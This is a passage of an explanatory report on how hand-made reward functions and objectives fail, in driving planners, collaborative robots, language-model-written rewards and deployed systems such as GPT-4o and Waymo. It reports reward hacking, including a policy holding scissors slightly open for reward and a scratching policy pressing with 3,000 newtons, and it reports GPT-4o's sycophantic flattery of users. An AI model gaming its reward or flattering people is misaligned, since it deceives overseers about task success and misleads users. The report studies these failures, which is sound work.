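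where h is 1 if the plan's first change of speed is close to the range that human drivers showed and falls to 0 as it moves further away. It is also 0 if the first stretch causes a collision or leaves the road.

With this reward, the planner succeeded in 95.2% of events, and its offset was −0.07 metres per second. The score of the resulting drive alone, without the comparison with human drivers, was enough to reach 94.4%. This score had the same terms and weights as in the training that had failed. The most important difference was that they were applied to the resulting drive, whereas the earlier training had applied them to plans that the car mostly discarded. Generating new camera images at every step during training did no better, at 93.0%, and took 19 times as long per simulated drive.

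The reversal did not occur when the researchers repeated the experiment on NAVSIM. Success was 88.3% after imitation, 89.6% after training on the score of single plans and 90.9% with the correction. They do not explain why training on the score did harm on the Toyota recordings but not on NAVSIM.

They also scored 14 published planners on the new recordings, without adapting them. DiffusionDriveV2 had used reinforcement learning to beat its predecessor on NAVSIM by 0.909 to 0.881, but here it lost by 0.646 to 0.748. Most of that difference comes from comfort across successive plans, which the original PDM Score does not include. The most common failure, and a more serious one, was driving into the stationary car in front when a queue of traffic began to move. Nine of 13 planners did so in at least half of the recorded moments when the vehicle was waiting in a queue.

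### Closed-loop tests have hand-made rules too

The closed-loop results that contradict the PDM Score come from simulators and depend on hand-written scoring rules. In the Toyota tests, the other road users follow their recorded movements whatever the car does. The researchers defined a stall, for example, by the car's final speed, its progress compared with the human's and whether it had a reason to stop. In their checks, the stall rule agreed with a manual inspection in 47 of 48 cases, and the recorded human drives succeeded in all 90 events. The events last only four seconds, so they cannot show what happens over a whole journey.

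*AutoAgent0* (2026) describes the NavSafe-∞ benchmark's score as the completed share of a task multiplied by penalties for infractions. Bench2Drive scores whole routes the same way and multiplies the score by 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian. A car that hits a pedestrian and then finishes the route scores 50, while one that stops safely after 40% of the route scores 40. The PDM Score would give zero to the plan that hits the pedestrian.

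Scoring rules can change a planner's score considerably. Hydra-NeXt scores 65.9 on Bench2Drive when slow driving reduces the driving score and 73.9 when the benchmark reports speed separately and allows more time. A higher score can also come with more crashes. In *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026), choosing among a planner's candidate plans by their predicted quality raised its average score in AlpaSim, but its collision rate rose slightly.

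Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, compared two versions of DrivoR in the closed-loop simulator HUGSIM. One was trained by imitating humans and the other by self-play, driving among copies of itself in simulation. The self-play version had the better average score, 38.5 against 35.7, but the imitation version scored higher on the most extreme scenes, where other cars try to cause a crash, by 32.5 to 21.6. The researchers watched the drives and found that the imitation version tended to drive fast and so got away from the attacking cars, while the self-play version gave way and often got stuck. Across the whole test, the imitation version's collisions happened at 5.3 metres per second on average, compared with 2.0 for the self-play version.

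## Experiments with robots that work near or touch people

Researchers testing a driving planner can at least compare it with a recorded human drive. They often have no such recording for a robot that shares a workbench with someone or helps them get dressed, and video does not show how hard the robot presses.

### A reward for a shared workspace

Chen (2023), in *Open Problems and Modern Solutions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describes a typical reward for this kind of work. An industrial robot arm has to reach a target while a person works in the same space. A depth camera tracks the person's arm. The software models that arm as one capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends, and the robot as four, and calculates the distance between them. The score for each step is

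R = λ₁ × R_risk + λ₂ × R_task

The risk term depends on the distance between the robot and the human arm, and the task term on reaching the target. In simulation, the designers tried weights of 1 and 1, 2 and 1, and 1 and 2. They also trained a network to supply an extra reward, which improved the results at all three settings. The robot never hit the arm, and with the extra reward it spent less time within 0.1 metres of the arm, the chosen safe distance, than with three other methods. Chen points out that people still picked the weights by hand and that it is unclear which weights are best.

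A more detailed reward comes from *A methodological framework and experimental protocol for proactive human–robot collaboration*, published in 2026. The designer chooses a weight for each of these terms:

| Term | What it rewards or penalises |
|---|---|
| Task | A reward for finishing each subtask and a larger one for finishing the whole job |
| Safety | A penalty for coming within a set distance of the person |
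| Synergy | A reward for starting the right action early, so that the person doesn't have to wait, and a penalty for misjudging what the person intends |
| Fluency | A penalty for abrupt movements |

If d is the distance to the person and d_safe is the set distance, the safety term inside that distance is

r_safe = −C × exp((d_safe − d) / σ)

C sets the size of the penalty, and σ sets how quickly it grows as the robot gets closer. With C = 1, d_safe = 0.5 metres and σ = 0.25 metres, the robot loses 1 point per step just inside the boundary, about 2.7 points at 0.25 metres and about 7.4 points at contact.

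Suppose each part the robot delivers earns 20 points. It can go round the bench, which takes 60 steps, or reach past the worker's arm, which takes 50 steps, two of them at a distance of 25 centimetres. Over 600 steps, these invented numbers give:

| Route | Parts delivered | Total if the safety weight is 1 | Total if it is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round the bench | 10 | 200 | 200 |
| Past the worker's arm | 12 | 175 | 207 |

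Halving the safety weight or moving the robot faster makes reaching past the arm the better choice. The penalty applies at every step and depends only on distance, so a robot that passes the arm at twice the speed spends one step there instead of two and loses half as many points. This raises the route's total to about 207, even with a safety weight of 1. The fluency term discourages jerky movement but not a high, steady speed, even though a faster robot hits harder. A designer could fix this by making the penalty also depend on speed.

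Some jobs require the robot to be close to people. The cost function in *Stochastic Decision-Making Framework for Human-Robot Collaboration in Industrial Applications* (2026) therefore penalises the robot for being too far from its human partner as well as for being too near. The penalty for being too near depends on the person's aggression and motivation, and another term penalises low motivation. The designer then needs a way to measure aggression and motivation, as well as weights for them.

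### When the person adapts

An arm that only has to avoid moving objects can use a very similar reward. The reward in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Trajectory Planning Under Uncertain Constraints* sums a term for the distance to the goal and a term for the distance to the nearest obstacle. But people, unlike obstacles, change their behaviour in response to the robot. If a worker learns that the robot tends to reach past on the left, they may start holding their left arm back. The measured distance then grows and the safety term improves, although the robot's behaviour hasn't changed. Similarly, if a worker gives up and takes whatever part the robot offers, the robot's predictions of their intentions may look correct.

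Simulated people capture little of this. *Human-Robot Gym* (Thumm, Trost and Althoff, 2024) provides eight simulated tasks in which a robot works with a person, including handovers and lifting a board together. The simulated person follows motion-capture recordings of real people, with between 8 and 15 recordings per task. The person waits at marked points for the robot to do its part but otherwise moves as recorded, so they can't flinch or learn to avoid the robot. Thumm and colleagues trained robots on seven recordings of the lifting task, and the robots did almost as well on two others. This shows that the robots had not just memorised the movements, but the people in the new recordings could not react to them either.

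*Learning to Collaborate from Simulation for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2019) jointly trained a robot and the simulated person it was dressing, using one shared reward. The researchers started with a reward function from earlier work in which a simulated character dressed itself. It rewarded progress in getting the limb into the garment and penalised stretching the cloth. With this function, the robot learned to stretch the garment against the person's neck or to shove the person hard.

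The researchers changed the progress term so that the robot gets the full reward, plus a bonus of the same size, once the limb is far enough into the sleeve. The robot gets no extra reward for pulling harder after that.

### Reward functions written by language models

In a method called Eureka, a language model writes a batch of reward functions as code, a program trains a policy on each, and the model revises the function whose policy scored best. In *Causal Reward World Models*, Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026) counted the failures among reward functions that Eureka and a later method, URDP, had produced for 20 tasks with simulated robot hands.

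| Method | Policy earned a high reward but failed the task | Reward gave no useful learning signal |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 10.4% | 21.2% |
| URDP | 4.7% | 12.6% |

In one task, the robot had to open a pair of scissors. The language model included a reward for the scissors being open, so the policy held them slightly open and kept receiving the reward.

These percentages cover all the reward functions the methods generated, including ones they later discarded. Eureka can discard a bad function because the simulator reports how often each policy succeeds. Such a measure isn't always available, and Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, note that designing one may be no easier than designing the reward. For their racing game, they had another model compare videos of the trained drivers instead.

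Yang and colleagues also tested whether reward functions would score a real robot's successful attempts above its failed ones. People steered a mobile robot through 25 successful and 25 failed attempts at each of three tasks. Reward functions that a language model had written without feedback gave the successful attempt the higher average reward in 63% of pairs for picking up a cube, 48% for lifting a pot and 51% for opening scissors. Guessing would be right half the time. When the model also had a map of which measurements affect success, drawn from training on other tasks, its reward functions ranked at least 94% of pairs correctly. Nobody worked beside the robot, so the tests did not cover comfort or contact force.

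### What two people could see on video

In the main comparison in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 wrote all the reward functions. Most of the methods compared trained 40 policies per search, in five rounds of eight. Some chose the best policy using the benchmark's own measures, while others had Claude Opus 5 judge from twenty video frames how much of the task the robot had completed.

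Two of the researchers also rated 257 video clips of the trained policies on a five-point scale. Their ratings matched the benchmark's scores much better on simple manipulation than on care tasks. The table gives the full results, with both averages converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Tasks | Correlation | 95% interval | Average benchmark score | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple manipulation, such as opening a drawer | 0.78 | 0.60 to 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
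| Simple simulated bodies, such as a hopping leg | 0.57 | 0.38 to 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Care, such as feeding or scratching an itch | 0.36 | 0.00 to 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Humanoid walking and crawling | 0.26 | 0.04 to 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The care and humanoid correlations are both low, but for different reasons. In the care tasks, the raters were too generous. The arm reached the patient and held a plausible pose, but the video often did not show whether the tool was touching the patient. The benchmark's score avoided this problem because it used the simulator's measurements of position and force.

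In the humanoid tasks, the raters were probably right and the score was wrong. The benchmark's hand-written reward was given for staying upright and moving forward, and some policies got it by flailing. Of 67 clips of learned policies, nine scored more than 75% of the full reward, and the raters found the movement unnatural in all nine. To check whether the reward or the training was at fault, the researchers wrote two silly policies by hand, one that hopped along facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both scored about as high as the learned policies, so the fault was in the benchmark's reward, which the language model had not written.

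The study is small. Both raters had co-written the paper and knew its purpose, although they did not know which method had produced each clip. Their completion ratings agreed well (a correlation of 0.83 on the 24 clips both rated), but they agreed less about whether the robot had moved naturally (0.54 on 17 clips). The interval for the care tasks is so wide that the true correlation could be anywhere from near zero to nearly as high as for simple manipulation.

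A language model that judges video faces the same difficulty as the human raters. For policies with high benchmark scores, Claude Opus 5's ratings were off by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for the humans. The model also rated some clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome. The researchers found this by watching the clips themselves and then rendered them again from a better angle.

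### Three kilonewtons on a patient's arm

In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a language model wrote the reward function for a policy trained to scratch a patient's itch. The policy earned at least 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms.

The benchmark's reward includes terms for force, but a run lasts 1,000 steps, and a policy that does well on most of them can still have a high total after one terrible step. The benchmark's separate success score is even less sensitive to such a step. It is the share of steps on which the tool is on target and the contact force meets a set condition, so a single step of crushing force lowers it by at most a tenth of a percentage point. The policy did score poorly on a third measure, which represents patients' preferences.

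The usual reference for judging a force of 3,000 newtons is ISO/TS 15066, an international specification for robots that share a workspace with people. According to a summary by the German research institute Fraunhofer IFF (2019), it divides the body into 29 parts and sets its limits at the point where pain begins. For quasi-static contact, such as a robot pressing an arm against a table, the limit is 150 newtons on the upper arm and 160 on the forearm. Both limits double for a brief impact. The simulated robot's force was therefore about 20 times the limit if it was pressing steadily, or about 10 times if the contact was brief.

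The limits are approximate. They draw on a University of Mainz study of 100 people, according to Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*. When Fraunhofer IFF looked for better data, it found only a few studies of impacts on volunteers. Simulators can also produce brief spikes of force that a real arm's motors could not. But a factor of ten is too large for uncertainty about the limits to explain.

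### A push that the robot misread

A person who works beside a robot can also correct it by hand. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, studied robots that change their objective when someone pushes them. The robot's objective is a weighted sum of costs. After a push, the robot compares its path before and after and updates each weight:

new weight = old weight − α × (value after the push − value before the push)

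Suppose that the robot is carrying a cup and that its objective includes its height above the table but not its distance from people. The weight on height is 1, and α, which sets how fast it learns, is 0.1. A woman thinks the arm is too close to her and pushes it away. The push also happens to lower the arm by 5 centimetres. The new weight is 1 − 0.1 × (−5) = 1.5, so the robot now tries harder to stay low. It moves closer to the table and comes just as close to her as before. (The numbers are invented, but Bobu and colleagues use the same situation as their opening example.)

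Their remedy is to check whether the push makes sense. If the woman had wanted the arm lower, she could have pushed it straight down with less effort. The robot therefore calculates

β = k / (2 × (effort used² − least effort needed²))

where k is the number of separate ways in which the person can push the arm. Suppose she pushed with 10 newtons, mostly sideways, and 3 newtons straight down would have lowered the arm by the same amount. The difference between the squares is 91. If she had pushed almost straight down with 3.5 newtons, it would have been 3.25, and β would have been 28 times as high. When β is low, the robot assumes that she was probably correcting something its objective leaves out, and hardly changes its weights.

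Twelve people tried this method with a real robot arm. In two of the four tasks, they had to correct something missing from the robot's objective, the cup's height in one task and its angle in the other. In those tasks, the robot that checked each push stayed significantly closer to the desired behaviour than one that learned from every push. In the other two tasks, the check made no significant difference. Participants reported fewer unwanted changes with the check. While developing the method, the researchers had recorded people pushing the arm away from themselves, but they did not include this correction in the learning trials.

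The check stops the robot from learning the wrong lesson, but the robot's objective still has no term for distance from people, so the robot will come just as close next time. Bobu and colleagues write that a robot should ideally identify what is missing and add it.

### Asking people about the robot's behaviour

Designers can also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare examples of the robot's behaviour and the training program turns their answers into a reward. The reward can then include things that are hard to write as a formula, such as whether a robot's approach feels threatening.

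In October 2026, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues reviewed this work in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They screened 199 records and kept 20 studies in which real people's feedback trained a robot and the researchers measured effects on both the robot and the people. Ten were pilot studies with fewer than 25 participants. The larger studies did not recruit the kinds of people who would use the robots. The most common measure of feedback was how much people gave. Only one study measured trust, and only one measured whether people felt safe.

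Coroiu and colleagues then ran an experiment on when to ask people for feedback. In virtual reality, 44 people sorted objects in a workshop while a humanoid robot fetched and carried crates, crossing paths with two other robots. The participants gave a thumbs up or thumbs down to rate whether the robot had kept enough distance from others. One group could open the rating screen whenever they liked, while the other group saw it after every third crate the robot delivered.

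| | Participants chose when to rate | The system asked |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of ratings per person | 5.2 | 9.2 |
| Share of ratings that were positive | 78% | 93% |

The system collected more ratings when it asked for them, with no clear increase in participants' mental workload, but these ratings were less informative than those participants gave at moments they chose themselves. The self-timed ratings matched much better with how safe participants later said they had felt in a questionnaire. There was also weak evidence that the self-timed ratings were more sensitive to how close the robot had come to hitting the participant.

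The researchers suggest two reasons why the prompted ratings were so positive. The screen appeared just after the robot completed a delivery, which may have invited approval. The robots also stopped automatically within one metre of anyone, so the distance was always "sufficient" to avoid a collision, even when the robot had come closer than people liked. A safety system can therefore make a robot's poor behaviour harder to detect from ratings.

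No robot learned from these ratings, so the experiment does not show how the timing would affect a trained policy. The participants were colleagues from the researchers' institute, not factory workers. The researchers also excluded four other people who gave no ratings. In a workplace, a robot would have to learn what such people want in some other way.

### How a safety shield works

Because a reward can't guarantee safety, designers often add a safety shield, a separate program that can override the learned policy. The shield in *Human-Robot Gym* always has a way to stop the robot ready. If the policy chooses a new action every 200 milliseconds, the shield runs 25 checks per action, one every 8 milliseconds. In each check, it plans one small step of the policy's chosen movement, followed by a manoeuvre that brings the robot to a complete stop. It then calculates everywhere the person's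 body could reach before the robot stops.

The shield allows the small step if the robot could stop before any possible collision. Otherwise, the robot follows the stopping manoeuvre from the last successful check. As long as the robot starts in a safe state, it always has a stopping manoeuvre that the shield has verified.

A robot that must always stop before contact cannot hand anything over, so the shield has a second mode, which allows contact but first slows the robot to 5 millimetres per second. At that speed, the last centimetre takes two seconds, several times as long as the handovers that people preferred in the water-bottle study by Kupcsik and colleagues. The shield slows the robot only when it detects a possible collision, but a handover always involves one.

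The shield limits the harm a bad reward can do, but it does not correct the reward. In the example of the robot that gets more reward by reaching past the worker's arm, if engineers add a shield after training, the robot will keep trying to take that route and the shield will keep stopping it. If the shield is active during training, the robot may learn to go round the bench, but only because it makes fewer deliveries when it is stopped. Wherever the shield permits a movement that startles or annoys the worker, the robot's behaviour still depends on the reward.

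A shield doesn't make a robot good at its job either. Thumm and colleagues trained robots with the shield on, and the robots learned to reach a target and to move objects around. But none of the four training methods they tried taught a robot to take an object from a person or to work with a person to build a stack.

The guarantee also depends on accurate measurements of the person's position and speed. The shield in *Human-Robot Gym* prevents a painful blow by limiting the robot's speed before contact. A robot that scratches or dresses someone also needs a limit on how hard it presses after contact. Even a limit on force may not be enough. Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots, quoted in Control Design, asked whether a robot with limited force would be acceptable if its job was to handle a knife.

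### How much industrial robots rely on learning

Many industrial robots that work beside people have hand-written safety rules of this general kind and little or no learned behaviour towards people. Coroiu and colleagues wrote in 2026 that existing collaborative robots "typically rely only on predefined safety rules" and do not adapt to live data about the people around them. These robots may still use learning for other tasks, such as recognising objects, and the statement does not include a count of how many robots use learned policies.

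Faroni, Spanò and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration*, describe a common arrangement in which the robot runs at full speed when nobody is near and drops to fixed lower speeds when someone enters marked zones. The people who assess the risks and set these speeds usually work separately from those who program the robot's movements, and manufacturers often hide the exact rules from the user.

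Their own system combines such rules with a network that learns from experience how much the safety system will slow the robot down in different situations. The robot then chooses its next task, such as which box to pick up, to keep its speed as high as possible. In packing experiments, this significantly shortened the time the robot needed. The network cannot change the speed limits, so a bad choice mainly makes the work take longer.

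Its objective is still a proxy. The robot scores well when the safety system does not slow it down, which usually means it is keeping clear of people. But if a sensor had a blind spot, working there would also score well, because the safety system would not slow the robot for a person it could not detect. A robot that only chooses between boxes has little opportunity to exploit this, but one that planned its own movements would have more.

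## Case records from deployed systems

Companies and public bodies have used systems with hand-made objectives for years, and some of these systems have failed in public. A flawed objective is only one possible cause. A sensor may have missed something, a hand-written rule may have overridden the learned part, or a person may have given the system wrong information. Three questions help to tell these causes apart:

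1. Is the objective on record?
2. Does the bad behaviour score well under it?
3. Did changing the objective change the behaviour?

If the behaviour scores badly on the objective, the fault is probably in the training or another part of the system. If it scores well, the objective may be the cause, but confirming this requires changing only the objective. Companies tend to change several things in one release, so the third answer is usually the weakest.

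| Case | On record? | Bad behaviour scores well? | Did a change help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-risk algorithm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Facebook's ranking of posts | Some of the weights | Yes | Unclear, because other policies changed too |
| Flattery by GPT-4o | The signals, without their weights | Probably | Yes, but OpenAI undid a whole update |
| Goblins in ChatGPT | One reward signal, in outline | Yes | Not yet shown |
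| Uber crash in Tempe | No, only a braking rule | Cannot tell | In a simulation that changed several parts |
| Waymo and school buses | No, only a priority between two aims | Probably | Violations continued |
| Waymo and flooded roads | No | Cannot tell | Not tried |

### A health algorithm that predicted cost

American health systems use commercial algorithms, which affect millions of people, to decide which patients with complex conditions should get extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used one. The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost, and health systems treated the prediction as a measure of how ill the patient was. Among patients with the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. Correcting the disparity would have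 raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm got costs right and illness wrong because Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them when they were equally ill. Suppose that two patients are equally ill, but one will cost $10,000 next year and the other $7,000, because the second finds it harder to see a doctor. A model that predicts exactly these costs has a squared-error loss of zero, and it ranks the second patient lower. A model that predicts $8,500 for both ranks them equally, as their health would justify, but it is wrong by $1,500 each time. Training would therefore push the second model towards the first. (The figures are invented.)

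Ordinary testing would not have caught this flaw. Engineers could check the predictions against the real costs of patients held out of training, but cost was the wrong quantity to test against. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) points out that conventional validation would have cleared the model, because cost is reliable and well measured.

Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a corrected algorithm, and *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) describes its predictions as much fairer and more accurate. The case therefore clearly answers all three questions, but it covers one algorithm at one academic medical centre, and Obermeyer and colleagues cautioned that the findings may not apply elsewhere.

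### Five points for an angry face

Facebook ranks posts using a weighted sum much like a hand-tuned reward function. The formula does not train a model, but the feed favours posts that score highly under it. Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that, from 2017, the formula gave an emoji reaction such as "love", "sad" or "angry" five times the weight of a "like". The aim was to promote posts that people engaged with.

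A Facebook employee soon warned that the weights could favour controversial posts over agreeable ones and inadvertently encourage spam and clickbait, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight as a 'like'*. For example, if a like is worth one point and an emoji reaction five, a photo of a baby with 300 likes and 20 "love" reactions would score 400. An attack on a local politician with 100 likes and 80 "angry" reactions would score 500, despite far fewer responses.

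Critics fairly objected to the Washington Post's coverage. The magazine Reason (2021) pointed out that "love" had the same weight as "angry", and that people clicked "love" 11 billion times a week and "angry" 429 million times. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, added that people choose these emojis less often than the default "like", so each one is a stronger sign of interest.

With equal weights, "angry" supplied less than 4% of the points that came from these two reactions, so anger probably didn't dominate the feed as a whole. This doesn't rule out the problem the employee warned about, because the formula ranks individual posts. The attack on the politician gets 400 points from "angry" reactions regardless of how many "love" reactions baby photos get.

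Facebook later cut the weight of "angry" to zero. The attack would then score 100, well below the baby photo. According to the Cato Institute, the cut followed further policy changes, so a calmer feed afterwards would not show that the weight had been responsible. An infuriating post can still collect likes and other reactions.

### The update that flattered people

Language models learn from several reward signals at once, and a small addition can upset the balance between them. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release.

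OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the reward in unusual detail. The company scores a model's answers by whether they are correct, helpful and safe, follow its published rules, and are liked by users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

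An invented example shows how this can happen without any fault in the main signal. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.3 and is added to the main signal, the honest answer has the higher total, 0.95 to 0.87. At a weight of 0.7, the flattering answer has the higher total, 1.23 to 1.15, even though the main signal's scores haven't changed.

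OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good, but none of its automated evaluations tracked sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data it had just added to the reward, so the trial had the same weakness as the reward. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the good results with users, and later called that the wrong decision.

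The evidence that the thumbs signal caused the problem is inconclusive. Late on the Sunday after the release, OpenAI reduced much of the harm by changing the written instructions that the model receives with every conversation, without changing the reward. The next day it began restoring the previous model, which removed the thumbs signal but also removed changes to the model's use of memory and newer data. The rollback therefore shows that something in the update caused the problem, but not which change. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, while the longer account says only that each change may have contributed.

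### Goblins and one reward signal

OpenAI later traced ChatGPT's frequent use of "goblin" and "gremlin" to a single training signal. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few "goblins" asked colleagues to count them. They found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%. Nobody was very worried at first because the words appeared in harmless metaphors, but they became even more common with GPT-5.4.

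OpenAI next found that ChatGPT's mentions of goblins were concentrated among users who had chosen its "Nerdy" personality (*Where the goblins came from*, 2026). This personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. It was instructed to use playful language, which explained part of the difference.

To find the rest, OpenAI compared training answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that did not. A reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets. This is rare direct evidence on the second question. The designers wanted playfulness, and the signal in effect rewarded mentions of creatures as a sign of it.

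OpenAI had applied the signal only when the Nerdy instructions were present. During training, however, mentions of goblins grew by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. This probably happened because OpenAI reused some of the model's answers as examples for later training. A search of the training examples for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with an excess of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. A designer who tests a reward only in the setting where it applies could therefore miss its effects elsewhere.

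OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often, although the trained network had not changed. OpenAI also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. Even without the Nerdy personality, GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, so OpenAI added an instruction to suppress the mentions in Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI's account gives no results for a model trained after both changes. If such a model stopped mentioning goblins, that would not show whether removing the reward signal or filtering the data was responsible.

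### The crash in Tempe

The objectives of self-driving cars are mostly secret, so records from the road rarely let us answer more than the first question. They can still show how a hand-set number contributes to an accident. On 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the car's last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

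| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the software registered or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | A vehicle, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | An unknown object, standing still |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | A bicycle, standing still |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | An unknown object partly in the car's lane, with room to steer round it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | A bicycle in the car's path, and an emergency |
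| 0.2 | 40.5 | A warning sound and a gradual slowdown |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it kept losing the information that she was crossing the road.

Uber's engineers had also defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or a jerk above 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software would hold back from braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. Uber told the NTSB that it added this delay because it was concerned that false alarms could make the car swerve or brake violently for no reason. After that second, if braking within the limits could no longer prevent a collision, the car would only slow gradually and sound an alert.

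Like the weights in an objective, this rule reflects a judgement about how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss. But it was a design parameter, and no learner had maximised it. The NTSB describes how the software detected and classified objects but does not give a training objective, so its description does not show whether the classifier had learned from a flawed loss.

The limit on jerk may have mattered more than the lost second. With a limit of 5 metres per second cubed, the brakes need 1.4 seconds to reach full force, and the car had only 1.2. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the car would have hit the woman at 30 to 35 mph instead of 39 if it had started braking as hard as the limit allowed when the emergency began. With the limit of 20 metres per second cubed that Uber adopted after the crash, it would have hit her at a little over 20 mph.

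Uber also removed the one-second delay, kept each object's history when its classification changed, and allowed for pedestrians who cross the road outside a designated crossing. It then simulated the accident with software from September 2018. The new version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking early enough to avoid her. Uber had changed so many things that the simulation doesn't show how much each flaw contributed to the accident. But the larger fault in the software was probably in perception and prediction, because a car that starts braking four seconds before impact has little need for an emergency rule.

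The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone as the probable cause. She would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity if she had been watching. Uber had switched from two operators per car to one the previous autumn, and had turned off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. The NTSB listed poor risk assessment and supervision of operators among the contributing factors.

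Uber reported no rise in false alarms after it removed the delay. By then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, so this doesn't show whether false alarms would have risen at the speeds it used in Tempe.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm extended. In autumn 2025, cars operated by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them. In Austin, Texas, one car started moving while a student was crossing the street.

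Waymo explained the behaviour in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Its software includes features that keep the cars from obstructing priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. While waiting for a school bus, a car could calculate that it was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and move off to clear the road.

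These features predated the trouble, which began with a release dated 20 August 2025 that changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. With the new predictions, the software more often classified the car as obstructing someone. The ranking of the two aims had caused no known harm while they seldom conflicted, but it became dangerous when this update to a different component made them conflict more often. Weighted objectives carry the same risk, because a wrong weight has no effect until the two terms compete.

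The filing describes a faulty order of preference and a repair that changed it, so that avoiding obstruction no longer took precedence over staying put for a school bus. It does not show whether the priority was a weight in a learned objective, a term in a planner's score or a plain rule. Waymo installed the new software on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025, along with other improvements to their behaviour around school buses. The company knew of 12 traffic citations related to the behaviour and no collisions.

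*US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026. The agency had found that most of the school bus incidents it knew of happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. It will assess whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

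This finding does not by itself mean that the repair failed, because the faulty behaviour had only about two months to appear before the repair and has had much longer since. If NHTSA had counted 20 incidents in two months before the repair and 30 in ten months after it, most would have come afterwards even though the monthly rate had fallen by 70%. These numbers are invented because NHTSA treats the real totals in its filing as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

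At least one of the later incidents involved a human mistake. On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up students. It then queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The NTSB gives these preliminary facts in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) and has not yet determined a probable cause. It has since added a 25 March incident in Austin to the investigation, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

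A badly ordered preference is a well-supported explanation for the autumn 2025 incidents, based on the company's own account. The cause of most later incidents is unknown.

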